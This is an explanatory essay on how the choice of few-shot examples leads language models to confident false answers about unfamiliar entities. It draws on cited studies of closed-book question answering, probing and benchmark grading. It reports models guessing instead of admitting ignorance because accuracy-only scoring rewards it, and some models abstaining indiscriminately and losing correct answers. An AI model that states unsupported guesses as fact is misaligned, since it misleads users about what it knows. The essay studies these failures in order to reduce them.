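# How the choice of few-shot examples leads language models to plausible false answers

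## What a closed-book few-shot prompt is, and how it can go wrong

A closed-book few-shot prompt shows a language model several solved questions and then one unsolved question, with no documents, search engine or database to consult. "Closed-book" means the model has to answer from what it learned in training. "Few-shot" refers to the solved questions, or examples, which many papers call demonstrations or shots. Developers use these prompts to measure how many facts a model has retained. Researchers have also used them to extract facts from models in bulk, for example in competitions to build knowledge bases.

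The examples are there to make clear what kind of answer the question calls for. Where the model has learned little or nothing about the person or place in the question, they can do more than that. They can supply a likely answer, and the model then states a believable falsehood. Six lines are enough for an illustration:

```
City of death of Jenő Hubay: Budapest
City of death of György Pauk: Budapest
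City of death of Pál Lukács: Budapest
City of death of Zoltán Kodály: Budapest
City of death of Annie Fischer: Budapest
City of death of Barnabás Köveskáli:
```

The first five lines are true. Hubay and Pauk were violinists, Lukács played the viola, Kodály was a composer and Fischer a pianist, and all five died in Budapest. Barnabás Köveskáli is an invented violinist. A language model continues a text with words that are likely to come next, so it would probably continue these lines with "Budapest", though this prediction is untested. Some models might answer differently, and a carefully trained one might respond that it has no record of Köveskáli.

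Each line has three parts: a subject (the musician), a relation (city of death) and an answer (the city). The subject also has an entity type, which is the category it belongs to, such as city, stadium or violinist. A model can infer little about Köveskáli beyond the type, though the name looks Hungarian and its place in the list suggests a musician. The answer prior is the distribution of answers a model would give if it had only the prompt and the entity's type. When a model has learned a lot about a person, that knowledge can outweigh the answer prior. An unfamiliar entity is one that does not exist or that the model has learned too little about to answer, so the model has no knowledge that could outweigh the prior.

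"Budapest" would then be a hallucination, a false or unsupported statement presented as fact. The definition includes unsupported statements because a guess can be correct by chance. If Köveskáli had been a real but forgotten violinist who did die in Budapest, the model would have made the same guess on the same grounds, and anyone scoring it against a reference list would have counted it as knowledge.

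### The same question after other examples

Changing the five examples changes the model's prior over answers, even though the question stays the same. In the table below, every person except Köveskáli is real, and every city is the true place of death. József Lendvay, a violinist born in 1974, is alive, so the correct answer for him is empty, written here as "none".

| Line | Uniform set | Varied set | Set with an empty answer |
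|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jenő Hubay: Budapest | Jenő Hubay: Budapest | Jenő Hubay: Budapest |
| 2 | György Pauk: Budapest | Johanna Martzy: Glarus | Johanna Martzy: Glarus |
| 3 | Pál Lukács: Budapest | György Fischer: Cologne | József Lendvay: none |
| 4 | Zoltán Kodály: Budapest | Ferenc Fricsay: Basel | Ferenc Fricsay: Basel |
| 5 | Annie Fischer: Budapest | Béla Babai: Nesconset | Béla Babai: Nesconset |
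| Question | Barnabás Köveskáli: | Barnabás Köveskáli: | Barnabás Köveskáli: |

In the uniform set, the examples point to one city. The varied set removes that influence but may not prevent the error. Every line still ends in a city, so a city remains the natural continuation. Budapest may well remain the most likely one, because the examples are only one source of the answer prior, and a model can also learn from its training text that many Hungarian musicians died there.

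The set with an empty answer differs from the varied set in one line, which shows that not every musician has a city of death. That line makes "none" a possible reply, which for an invented violinist is at least closer to the truth than a city. But "none" after Lendvay's name means that he has not died, so if a model gives the same reply for a real violinist who died in 1931, merely because it has learned nothing about him, that reply is also false.

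The model should abstain when asked about that violinist, meaning it should decline to answer because it lacks the knowledge. Many papers call this refusal, a word that elsewhere often means turning down a harmful request. None of the three sets contains an example of abstention, such as a line ending in "I don't know", which differs in meaning from a line ending in "none".

### Where the format came from

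Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) introduced the term "closed-book question answering" in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*. Most question-answering systems of the time either received a passage that contained the answer or searched a collection of text for one, like a student in an open-book exam. The researchers instead fine-tuned T5, a family of language models, by continuing its training on questions with their answers, and then gave it new questions with no supporting text. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, a model with 220 million parameters answered 29.1% correctly, and one with 11 billion answered 50.1%. Extra training on filling in missing names and dates raised the larger model's score to 60.5%.

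They also noticed this failure, listing among their model's drawbacks that it "hallucinates realistic-looking answers when it is unsure". The prompt contained no examples that could have caused this, but fine-tuning had trained the model to output the text of an answer, which may have encouraged the same behavior.

In the same year, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) applied few-shot prompting to closed-book questions in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They presented GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, and tested it without fine-tuning its weights. In the few-shot setting, they put typically between 10 and 100 solved examples in the prompt. They called it one-shot when the prompt had one example, and zero-shot when it had only an instruction. For each test question, they drew the examples at random from the task's training set. The percentages of correct answers on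 three closed-book question sets were as follows.

| Question set | No examples | One example | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| Natural Questions | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 |
| WebQuestions | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 |

Adding examples raises the score by 27 points on WebQuestions and 7 on TriviaQA. The randomly drawn examples are unlikely to have contained the missing facts for so many questions, and the model's weights had not changed. Brown and colleagues tentatively suggested that the WebQuestions questions or the style of their answers were unusual for GPT-3, and that the examples let it adapt. If so, a good part of GPT-3's apparent ignorance without examples was a failure to give answers in the form that the scoring accepted. This is the argument for showing examples, and any proposal to drop them has to address it.

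### Choosing examples by similarity

Nobody has to pick five Budapests on purpose. A common way of choosing examples can produce such a list by itself, given a suitable pool of solved questions. In similarity selection, the prompt for each new question contains the solved questions most like it. The procedure has a few steps:

1. An encoder, a separate neural network, turns every question in the pool into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie close together.
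2. The same encoder embeds the new question.
3. A program ranks the pool by closeness to the new question. The usual measure is cosine similarity: for embeddings q and e it is (q · e) / (‖q‖ ‖e‖), which reaches 1 when the two point in the same direction.
4. The program takes the top k questions, attaches their answers and puts them in front of the new question.

*What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) recommends choosing examples similar to the question being asked, and its results support this. In a small trial on 100 Natural Questions items, GPT-3 answered 46% correctly when given the ten examples nearest to the question and 31% when given the ten farthest. On the full test set, with 64 examples per prompt, it answered 28.6% correctly with random examples and up to 41.6% with similar ones.

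One of their baselines suggests where some of that gain may come from. Without using GPT-3, they found the nearest training question to each test question and copied its answer, which was right 24% of the time. A model can therefore do better on this test set by relying on the answers to similar questions, but this is harmful when those questions ask where other people died.

Selecting examples by similarity is still the dominant approach, according to Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*. In their own experiments, they embedded only the questions, ranked them by cosine similarity and took the top k. The most similar examples beat the least similar ones on a task of sorting bank customers' queries into categories, but did worse on mathematics problems with worked solutions. Their explanation is that similar questions in a sorting task tend to share a label, while two similar-looking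 mathematics problems may need different methods.

They did not test recall of single facts, but the first half of that explanation applies here too. The encoder is not given the answers. It groups questions about Hungarian string players because the questions are similar, and the answers end up similar too because Hungarian string players often die in the same city. How often this happens depends on the pool. A pool with many emigrants could just as well return the varied set, whose subjects are also Hungarian musicians.

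### Three errors behind one wrong answer

A model may wrongly answer "Budapest" for at least three reasons, and the output alone is not enough to tell which one applies.

A question may have no answer. Lendvay is still alive, so the correct reply is the empty answer. For Köveskáli, who never existed, it is better still to say that no such violinist seems to exist. The best answer can also depend on when the model's training text ends. Pauk died in November 2024, so if the text ends before then, "none" is the best answer it could support, and the line about him in the uniform set gives the model new information.

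In other cases, an answer exists but the model has not learned it. For example, an orchestral violinist might have died in Szeged in 1931, with only one obituary, in a local newspaper. A model that was never trained on the obituary, or was trained on it once and retained nothing, could correctly answer "Szeged" only by luck, so it should abstain. The model may be unable to distinguish this case from that of the invented violinist, so the term "unfamiliar entity" covers both, although a scorer with access to the facts would accept different replies in each case.

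The remaining possibility is that the model knows the answer but gives a different one. "Knows" here means that some reasonable wording of the question reliably produces the correct answer. A model might give Glarus for Johanna Martzy when asked plainly, but Budapest after five examples ending in Budapest. Abstaining would then lose a correct answer that a better prompt would have produced.

Liu and colleagues printed some answers that help to distinguish the last two cases. Asked where the Dewey decimal system came from, GPT-3 answered "the Library of Congress" after random examples and "Melvil Dewey" after similar ones. The paper shows three of the 64 similar examples, which concern the formula for the area of a circle, the name Jack Russell and the letters of the alphabet. None of the three mentions Melvil Dewey, so the name probably came from the model's own memory, though the other 61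 examples are not shown. The researchers' interpretation is that the random examples had led GPT-3 to treat the question as one about a place.

Another question was about the Mughal Gardens of Rashtrapati Bhavan, the Indian president's residence. GPT-3 answered Shalimar gardens after random examples and Persian gardens, which is correct, after similar ones. One of the similar examples was practically the same question, with the Persian style as its answer. The similar examples raised the score by one correct answer in both cases, but only the Dewey answer is evidence of something the model had learned.

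Changing the examples can reveal that a model knows a fact, but the new examples can also give away the answer. Researchers have to rule this out before concluding that the model knew the fact. Failure under one prompt is weaker evidence that the model lacks the fact, because the model may succeed under another prompt, and no finite number of failures proves it.

Some apparent errors come from the scoring or the question rather than the model. Roberts and colleagues read 150 Natural Questions answers that automatic scoring had marked wrong and found that only 62% were truly wrong. Another 20 were correct but worded differently, 20 were correct but missing from the reference list, and 17 were for questions that nobody could answer without knowing the date or the article behind them. For one of those 17, about who was Secretary of State for Northern Ireland, the reference answer was Karen Bradley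 and the model named her predecessor, James Brokenshire.

### Where such prompts are in use now

Developers still use closed-book few-shot prompts to test base models, which have had their main training on text but not the later training to follow instructions. A base model only continues text, so examples are a convenient way to show it that a short answer should come next. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek-AI tested three of its base models on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of short factual questions, with 25 examples in the prompt. The new model's answers matched the reference 42.3% of the time. In the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the developer Arcee reports that its base model scored 83.3% on TriviaQA with five examples. We can't tell from the number of examples how alike they were, or whether any of them showed an empty answer or an abstention. Nor can we tell from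 an accuracy figure how many of the remaining answers were false and how many were admissions of ignorance.

For models that follow instructions, a written instruction can replace the examples, and its wording then matters a great deal. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) describes a closed-book test on facts about which sources disagree. Its prompt has no examples and includes the instruction "if you genuinely do not know, say so rather than guessing". *Beyond Math and Code* (2026) instead scores five closed-book question sets under an "answer-required protocol". The six models in that study have between 3 and 14 billion parameters, and they got between 2.0% and 5.7% of SimpleQA questions right before the study's own training method improved their scores somewhat. Requiring small models to answer questions they can almost never get right is likely to produce hallucinations.

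## A simple theory of how examples fill a gap in knowledge

When a model has learned nothing about a subject, it has to base its answer on something else, partly on general patterns in the training text. Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* gives the example of a sentence that breaks off after "my friend Mr." Anyone forced to complete it might choose "Smith", because it is the most common surname. Solved examples add a source of guesses specific to the prompt, and four things can carry over from them into the answer.

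One thing the examples convey is the type of answer. After five lines that end in cities, a model will probably produce a city and not a year or a country. Conveying the type is the main reason for showing examples, and probing experiments suggest that it is also most of what models learn from them. This does no harm when the subject is familiar, but it makes an error about an unfamiliar subject more believable, since a reader would notice something wrong with "City of death of Barnabás Köveskáli: 1931" but not with "Budapest".

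Examples can also show which answers are common. In the uniform set, Budapest follows all five names, so a model could reasonably infer that most musicians in this list died there.

A model can copy its answer from a single example. No city occurs twice in the varied set, but a model might still take Nesconset from the last example, or Glarus from the one about Johanna Martzy, who was a violinist like the person in the question. Copying is sometimes a good strategy, as the copying baseline of Liu and colleagues showed. In the uniform set, copying and frequency both lead to Budapest, so we cannot tell from that prompt which one produced the answer.

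Finally, the examples can imply that every question has an answer, as the uniform and varied sets do. This affects whether the model names a city at all, while the type, the frequencies and the copied line affect what it names.

### The formula

A short formula puts these influences together with what the model has learned about the subject:

```
P(answer | examples, subject)  ∝  P(answer | examples, entity type)  ×  E(answer, subject)
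```

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the two terms are multiplied for each possible answer and the products are rescaled to add up to 1. The first term is the answer prior. E stands for the model's evidence about this particular subject, and is large for answers that fit what the model learned in training and small for others.

For an unfamiliar subject, E has about the same value for every answer. Multiplying the answer prior by E and rescaling therefore leaves the prior almost unchanged, so the reply depends almost entirely on the prior. Any hints in the examples that shift the prior then directly affect the reply.

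This theory is an illustration, not a description of the computation inside a neural network. It assumes that the examples do not change E, which may be false because a prompt can affect how well a language model recalls a fact. The numbers below are invented to show how the parts of the theory interact.

### Working through the Budapest prompt

It helps to split the answer prior into two steps: whether there is a city to name, and which city it is.

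Laplace's rule of succession is a convenient way to estimate, from a few observations, how likely it is that there is a city. If something happened s times in n trials, the rule gives the probability that it happens next time as (s + 1)/(n + 2). The uniform set has no empty answers in five lines, so the probability of an empty answer is 1/7, or 14%. With two empty answers in five, it is 3/7, or 43%.

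Suppose that a model is guessing the city where a Hungarian musician died. Before it sees any examples, it gives Budapest a probability of 40%, and this belief carries the weight of ten observations. That is equivalent to having seen ten such musicians, four of whom died in Budapest. Adding five examples with the answer Budapest makes the count nine out of fifteen, which raises the probability to 60%.

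The table shows the same calculation for the three sets of examples from the previous section, and for a version of the uniform set in which "none" replaces two of the Budapests. The last column is the probability that there is a city times the probability that it is Budapest.

| Examples | Empty answer | Budapest, if there is a city | Budapest overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform set | 1/7 = 14% | 9/15 = 60% | 51% |
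| Varied set | 1/7 = 14% | 5/15 = 33% | 29% |
| Set with an empty answer | 2/7 = 29% | 5/14 = 36% | 26% |
| Uniform set, two lines changed to "none" | 3/7 = 43% | 7/13 = 54% | 31% |

Varying the cities nearly halves the probability of Budapest, but Budapest is still the most likely reply. In the set with an empty answer, "none" is slightly more likely than Budapest. A model that always outputs its most likely reply would therefore switch from a false city to "none" because of one line about József Lendvay.

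The results depend heavily on the assumptions. If the 40% carried the weight of a hundred observations instead of ten, five examples of Budapest would raise it only to 43%, and the choice of examples would hardly matter. Laplace's rule also assumes that every rate of empty answers is equally likely at the start. A model trained on many questions with answers would probably assign a low probability to empty ones from the start, so 14% is likely too high. Only experiments can show how much weight real models give to five examples.

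### How much knowledge it takes to resist the examples

For a real violinist who died in Szeged, that city might have had a probability of 3% before the examples. The five Budapest lines lower it to 2% (0.3 out of 15) and raise Budapest to 60%. For simplicity, this calculation ignores the empty answer and all other cities.

If the model has no evidence about the violinist, Szeged's probability is 2/(2 + 60), or 3%. If the model learned evidence in training that favors Szeged by 100 to 1, the comparison becomes 200 to 60 and Szeged is the more likely of the two at 77%, so good knowledge of the subject can outweigh misleading examples.

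Weaker knowledge may not withstand the effect of the examples. Suppose the evidence is 20 to 1 for Szeged. Without examples, the overall odds are 60 to 40 for Szeged, and the model gives the right city. After the uniform set, the odds are 40 to 60, and the model gives the wrong one, because the evidence needed to break even has risen from about 13 to 1 to 30 to 1. This is one way a model could know an answer and still give a different one, as in the hypothetical case of Martzy and Glarus.

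The evidence can also be wrong instead of missing. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) cautions that incorrect responses don't always come from random guessing, since models also reproduce common human misconceptions. If many web pages wrongly placed a violinist's death in Vienna, E would favor Vienna, and better examples would help little. This theory covers only errors that arise because E is flat or weak.

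### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

The formula has the form of Bayes' rule, which combines a prior belief with evidence. In-context learning means picking up a task from the examples in a prompt. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) gave a reason to expect language models to roughly follow Bayes' rule, at least in how they treat those examples.

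Their starting point is that training documents hang together. A short biography typically moves from a name to a nationality and then to an occupation. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer what pattern the document follows, which the researchers call its latent concept. Given a prompt that lists names and nationalities, the same habit of inference identifies a concept that fits all the examples. In symbols:

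```
p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) · p(concept | prompt) d(concept)
```

The model averages the predictions of all possible concepts, weighting each by its probability given the prompt. As examples accumulate, more of the weight goes to one concept.

Prompts differ from ordinary documents, though, because a list of examples can jump from "German" straight to "Mahatma Gandhi", which a biography seldom does. Xie and colleagues proved that the inference can still succeed in a simplified world where each concept is a hidden Markov model, which moves between hidden states with fixed probabilities and emits a word at each step. If the information about the concept inside each example outweighs the confusion caused by the joins between examples, the language model's top prediction approaches the best possible one as the number of examples grows. Longer examples carry more information.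 The proof assumes that the language model has matched its training text perfectly and that the concept behind the prompt is among those it trained on.

They then trained small networks on 1,000 synthetic documents, about 10 million tokens in total, generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. In-context learning failed when all the training documents came from one concept, when the transitions between words were random, or when the prompts followed concepts absent from training.

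The account suggests how the frequency leak might arise. Two kinds of document fit the uniform set: a list of where Hungarian musicians died, and a list of Hungarian musicians who died in Budapest. If 40% of the lines in the general list end in Budapest, the chance of five in a row is 0.4⁵, or about 1%, compared with 100% in the narrower list. Even if only one such list in a hundred were narrower, the two kinds would be about equally probable after five lines. The probability of Budapest for the next name, whoever it is, would then be about 70%. This differs from the 60% above because the assumptions differ, but both calculations shift the probability in the same direction.

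The work supports the idea that examples shape the model's prior over answers. However, the synthetic documents contained no facts about individual people, so the work does not test how a model weighs that prior against knowledge of a subject. It also does not test what happens when a model may abstain, because the predictor in the proof always outputs its most likely answer.

### Objections to the Bayesian account

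Some of the theory's difficulties appear in the original experiments. Reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40%, and earlier researchers had seen similar sensitivity in GPT-3. The counting model above cannot produce this effect, because the count stays at nine Budapests out of fifteen in any order. In some settings the networks also did better with no examples than with a few. Xie and colleagues suspected that the unnatural format of the prompt was distracting, which would mean that examples can cause errors without leaking information.

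The proof also relies on strong assumptions. According to the survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), later theorists relaxed them or reached Bayesian conclusions in other ways.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a consequence of the account and concluded that it is false. Suppose a model sees the results of 50 patients in a trial and predicts the next result. If it first invents results for more patients and adds them to the list, its prediction should stay the same on average, because the invented results contain no new information. Statisticians call this the martingale property, and any Bayesian learner has it when the order of the data doesn't matter.

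The researchers gave language models, including Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 50 simulated coin flips and asked them to generate either 25 or 100 more. Most of the models kept the property in the short runs, with GPT-4 the main exception, but they violated it more often in the long runs. When the data were numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly violated the property, even in runs half as long as the data. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also violated it in a simple written task about symptoms and diseases.

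These models are now old and the data were artificial, as the researchers acknowledge. A prompt with five examples and one short answer is also closer to the short runs, where the account held up better. Still, the results are a good reason not to treat "60%" as a forecast for a real model. The explanation of the Budapest error doesn't depend on exact Bayesian inference, only on repeated answers in the examples becoming more likely in the reply and on knowledge of the subject being able to outweigh them.

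### Why a model guesses at all

None of this explains why a model with no evidence would name a city instead of answering "I don't know." Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace such guessing to both stages of training. They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to respond only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. The prompt contained no solved examples, so such errors can occur without them.

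Their argument about pretraining, the main stage of training on text, compares writing with judging. A model that cannot tell a true birthday from 364 false ones will produce false ones when it writes. For any base model trained on error-free text, they prove that

```
err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ
```

Here err is the proportion of false statements in the model's output, and err_iiv is the error rate on an "Is it valid?" task, which uses a simple cutoff on the model's own probabilities to separate true statements from random false ones. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and their ratio is small when there are many ways to be wrong. The last term, δ, is the model's calibration error, or how far its probabilities depart from actual frequencies. The researchers argue that ordinary pretraining keeps δ small.

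For facts that follow no pattern, the bound is simpler. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text occur exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing's idea that the proportion of items seen only once is a good estimate of how much remains unseen. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) derived an earlier version of the bound, and the 2025 paper extends it to prompts and to replies of "I don't know".

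Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations come from fitting the distribution of language itself, rather than from badly chosen openings that a model cannot complete truthfully. The choice of examples could still matter, because the paper's bound concerns the average number of errors over many prompts. It does not determine which false answer a model gives, or whether one prompt produces more errors than another for the same question. The paper's model of patternless facts also treats every answer as equally likely in advance, which is nearly true of birthdays. Cities of death are much more unevenly distributed, so an answer prior can have more influence there.

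### How grading rewards guessing

After pretraining, developers train models further, partly to reduce such errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests undermine this effort. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine used right-or-wrong grading with no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave it partial credit at most.

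The effect on rankings can be large. IBM's *The hidden incentives driving AI hallucinations* describes a comparison from the same research on SimpleQA. OpenAI's o4-mini looked more accurate than a small GPT-5 model, but it guessed far more often and was wrong 75% of the time. The GPT-5 model abstained more and made fewer mistakes.

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to penalize errors and to state the penalty in the prompt. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1. If the model's probability of being correct is p, its expected score for answering is

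```
p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)
```

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. So the model should answer only if its confidence exceeds the threshold. A threshold of 0.5 implies a penalty of 1 point, 0.75 a penalty of 3 and 0.9 a penalty of 9. (The paper prints 2 for the threshold of 0.75, which does not match its own formula.) A threshold of 0 brings back ordinary grading.

Under this rule, examples can also do harm by raising the model's confidence in a guess above the threshold for answering. In the illustrative figures, the model gives Budapest 29% after the varied set, so at a threshold of 0.5 it should abstain. After the uniform set it gives Budapest 51% and should answer, with an expected gain of 0.03 points, although it has learned nothing about Köveskáli. At a threshold of 0.75 it would expect to lose 0.94 points by answering, so it should abstain even after the uniform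 set. If the five musicians were a fair sample of people like the subject, the higher confidence would be justified, and the guess would often be right for real musicians, but it is always wrong for an invented one.

Grading affects base models less directly, because they have not had the later training that tests help shape. It may still affect their prompts. A developer who picks examples to maximize accuracy has no reason to include one that ends in "I don't know", since abstentions score nothing.

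### Replies and tests up to 2026

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues published a successor to the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in *Nature* in May 2026. They again blame accuracy-based grading for unwarranted guesses. Their scoring rule now gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for an abstention. The scale has changed, but a model should still answer only when its confidence exceeds t. In a case study, four leading models abstained more often as this threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all four scored lower than a model that always abstained.

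Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested whether a rise in abstention shows that a model is applying the threshold it was given. The test used twelve versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain", they abstained on 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but the rate fell by less than one percentage point.

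The models abstained without weighing their chances of being right. Even when Moon told them the probability that a candidate answer was correct, their choices still barely depended on the threshold, with a score of 0.037 on a scale from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (following it exactly). When forced to answer, they were right on 35 to 61% of the questions, so they must have missed many correct answers by abstaining on 91%.

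Larger models may do better. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Google's Gemma 27B tended to abstain when its confidence fell below about 39%, without any instruction about thresholds. When it was given a threshold, its confidence affected whether it abstained, but too weakly, so one extra percentage point of confidence offset a rise of only 0.66 points in the threshold.

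Moon's result is relevant to the leaked assumption that every question has an answer. Merely mentioning that the model could abstain had a very large effect, as one would expect if models usually don't treat abstention as an option. But Moon used instructions, not solved examples, and the change looks more like following a format than assessing what information the model had.

Other replies concern the argument's implications. Kate Soule, who manages IBM's Granite models, warned in an IBM article that a model that always responded "I don't know" would be of little use either. Santosh Vempala, one of the paper's authors, told IBM that penalizing "I don't know" less than a wrong word during pretraining might have undesirable side effects. Storchan (2026), in *IA : le modèle économique de ChatGPT repose sur les hallucinations*, reads the 2025 paper as a statement of OpenAI's position as well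 as a technical contribution, and takes it to mean that hallucinations are inherent in the statistical design of language models. But the paper treats errors as inevitable only for base models, and describes a system that would never hallucinate because it looks up a fixed set of questions in a database and responds "I don't know" to all others.

### What the theory predicts

If examples fill gaps in knowledge, misleading ones should do little harm where there is no gap. When a model's knowledge favors the right answer by thousands to one, that easily exceeds the 30 to 1 needed to overcome the uniform set. Researchers could test this by asking the same questions with different examples and sorting the results by how familiar the model is with each subject. If errors rose just as much for famous subjects, a distracting format would be a better explanation than a leak.

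The loss of correct answers should be greatest for half-known subjects, such as the violinist with evidence of 20 to 1. For a wholly unknown subject, there is no correct answer to lose, and a new set of examples may only replace one wrong city with another. In that case, the examples do harm by leading a model to name a city when it would otherwise have abstained. An experiment that forces an answer every time would not detect this harm.

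The wrong answers should also be of the type shown in the examples, and they should often repeat answers from the examples. A wrong answer that names a city would be weak evidence, because the question already asks for a city, and so would the answer Budapest, because the training text already favors it. A stronger test would replace every Budapest in the examples with Vienna, using musicians who did die there, and check whether the wrong answers change to Vienna. Mixing the cities and changing their order would help separate the effect of frequency from copying.

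Finally, examples with empty answers or abstentions should reduce false answers about unfamiliar subjects. Researchers would also have to count the correct answers lost, since a model could achieve the same reduction by abstaining on everything. The useful result would be far fewer false answers about unfamiliar subjects and almost as many correct answers about familiar ones. The model would have to tell the two kinds of subject apart, and researchers have found internal signals of familiarity that might allow it to. If false and correct answers fell together, the experiment would show only that models imitate the replies in their examples.

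## Probing experiments: examples teach the type of answer, not the fact

In theory, examples can influence an answer in several ways, and only experiments can show which ones matter in real models. Much of the early evidence comes from probing, or asking a model thousands of simple factual questions and looking for patterns in the answers. The first of these experiments used masked language models, such as Google's BERT, released in 2018. These models fill in a blank using the words on both sides of it, whereas GPT-3 and its successors generate text from left to right.

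Researchers usually tested masked models on LAMA, a benchmark that Petroni and colleagues published in 2019. It turns facts from a knowledge base into sentences with a missing word. The fact that Steve Jobs was born in California becomes "Steve Jobs was born in ___", and the model ranks the words in its vocabulary by how well they fit. Precision is the percentage of sentences for which the model ranks the correct word first. BERT did well enough that Petroni and colleagues suggested such models might one day replace knowledge bases. Other researchers then asked how much of the score came from guessing.

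### Answers that hardly depend on the subject

In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) tested the larger version of BERT on two datasets covering the same 41 relations. In the first, LAMA, the five most common answers for a relation account for 48% of its questions on average. They built the second, WIKI-UNI, by sampling 50,000 facts per relation from the Wikidata knowledge base and keeping an equal number of facts for each remaining answer. In WIKI-UNI, London is no more common as a birthplace than any other city, and the five most common answers account for only 8% of the questions.

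BERT's predictions had nearly the same distribution in WIKI-UNI as in LAMA. It gave its five most frequent answers to a relation on 58% of the questions in LAMA and 52% in WIKI-UNI. In more than half of the relations, the two sets of predictions had a correlation above 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect match. If BERT had been recalling facts, it should have named the popular cities much less often in WIKI-UNI, where they were much less often correct. Precision also fell from 30.36% to 16.47%, but that alone would not prove that BERT was guessing, because a set with evenly spread answers includes more obscure places, and BERT may have learned less about the people connected with them.

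To find out where the predictions came from, the researchers replaced the subject's name with a second blank, as in "___ was born in ___", and recorded BERT's probabilities for the last word. Without the name, only the wording could guide the prediction. In more than half of the relations, these probabilities still had a correlation above 0.6 with BERT's predictions for real subjects in WIKI-UNI. Cao and colleagues describe this as guided guessing, in which the wording supplies a distribution of answers and the subject has a moderate influence on it. The test comes close to measuring the answer prior directly, although it removes the entity type along with the name.

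Later researchers have reused the method. *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!* (2024) describes a way to estimate a prompt's bias from a query with a meaningless subject and then correct for it. Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba (2024) give an extreme case in *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?*. When the sentence pattern described something that contains a meaningless subject "as one of its elements", "science" received 53% of the probability, compared with an average of 8% across all patterns for the same relation.

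A biased wording can raise the score. For the city where a person worked, BERT's precision was 11% with the pattern "used to work in" and 40% with "was born in", even though the second pattern describes birthplace. Cao and colleagues explain that the second pattern biases BERT toward cities that are common answers in LAMA. A developer who picks examples purely by the precision they produce could likewise choose ones that bias the model toward common answers.

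### Guessing from a name

The subject's remaining influence does not have to come from knowledge either. In *E-BERT*, Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019) asked the smaller version of BERT for the native language of five French-speaking actors. It answered French for Jean Marais, Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, Albanian for Orane Demazis, Spanish for Sylvia Lopez and English for Annick Alane. The correct answer for Marais is weak evidence of knowledge, since a model that had never encountered him could have guessed it from "Jean".

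The researchers measured the effect by deleting questions whose names hinted at the answer. They first removed those where the subject's name contained the answer, such as who makes the Apple Watch. For questions about people's origins, languages and places of death, they then asked BERT which language, city or country each part of the name was common in, and deleted the question if the correct answer was among its top three guesses. The larger BERT's precision fell from 30.6% to 24.6% after the first step and to 23.0% after the second, so most of the loss came from answers that were visible in the question. The filter for personal names applied to only a few relations but removed more than half of the questions about nationality and native language.

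They also built a version of the smaller BERT that received a vector representing the person or thing in place of the spelled-out name. Its score fell from 29.1% to 28.2% on the harder questions, while the ordinary version's score fell from 29.2% to 20.2%. The difference supports the idea that ordinary BERT relied on how names look.

An invented subject's name can itself give a model evidence, which complicates the theory's assumption that the model has none. In the Budapest prompt, Köveskáli's Hungarian-looking name and the examples lead to the same guess. An experiment on the effect of examples would have to vary the names too, to separate the two influences.

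### Word statistics in the training text

A model's answer can also depend on how often words occurred together in its training data. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2022) tested 32 masked models for three such effects. A model might repeat, word for word, a sentence from its training data. It might give the answer that most often appears with the subject, such as Chicago for Barack Obama's birthplace, regardless of the word "born". Or it might give the answer that most often follows the phrase, whoever the subject is.

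The researchers compared closely matched cases because retraining the models on altered text, which would have been the cleanest test, was too expensive. For example, for a given subject and question, they took the two answers that occur most often with that subject and measured how much more often the model predicted the more common one. They used a diagram of assumed causes to adjust for other factors. This method works only if the diagram includes every important common cause, which they acknowledge they cannot test.

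The smaller BERT was 18.5 percentage points more likely to choose an answer if it was the one that appeared most often with the subject in the training text. The increase was 12.4 points if the answer was the one that appeared most often with the phrase, and only 3.0 points if the exact sentence was in the training text. Across 25 retrained copies of BERT, these effects averaged 17.8, 9.1 and 3.7 points. In RoBERTa, a different model that the researchers retrained on the same text, the phrase had a larger effect (16.6 points) than the subject (5.8 points). Most of the effects were close to zero in networks with random weights, as they should be if training causes them.

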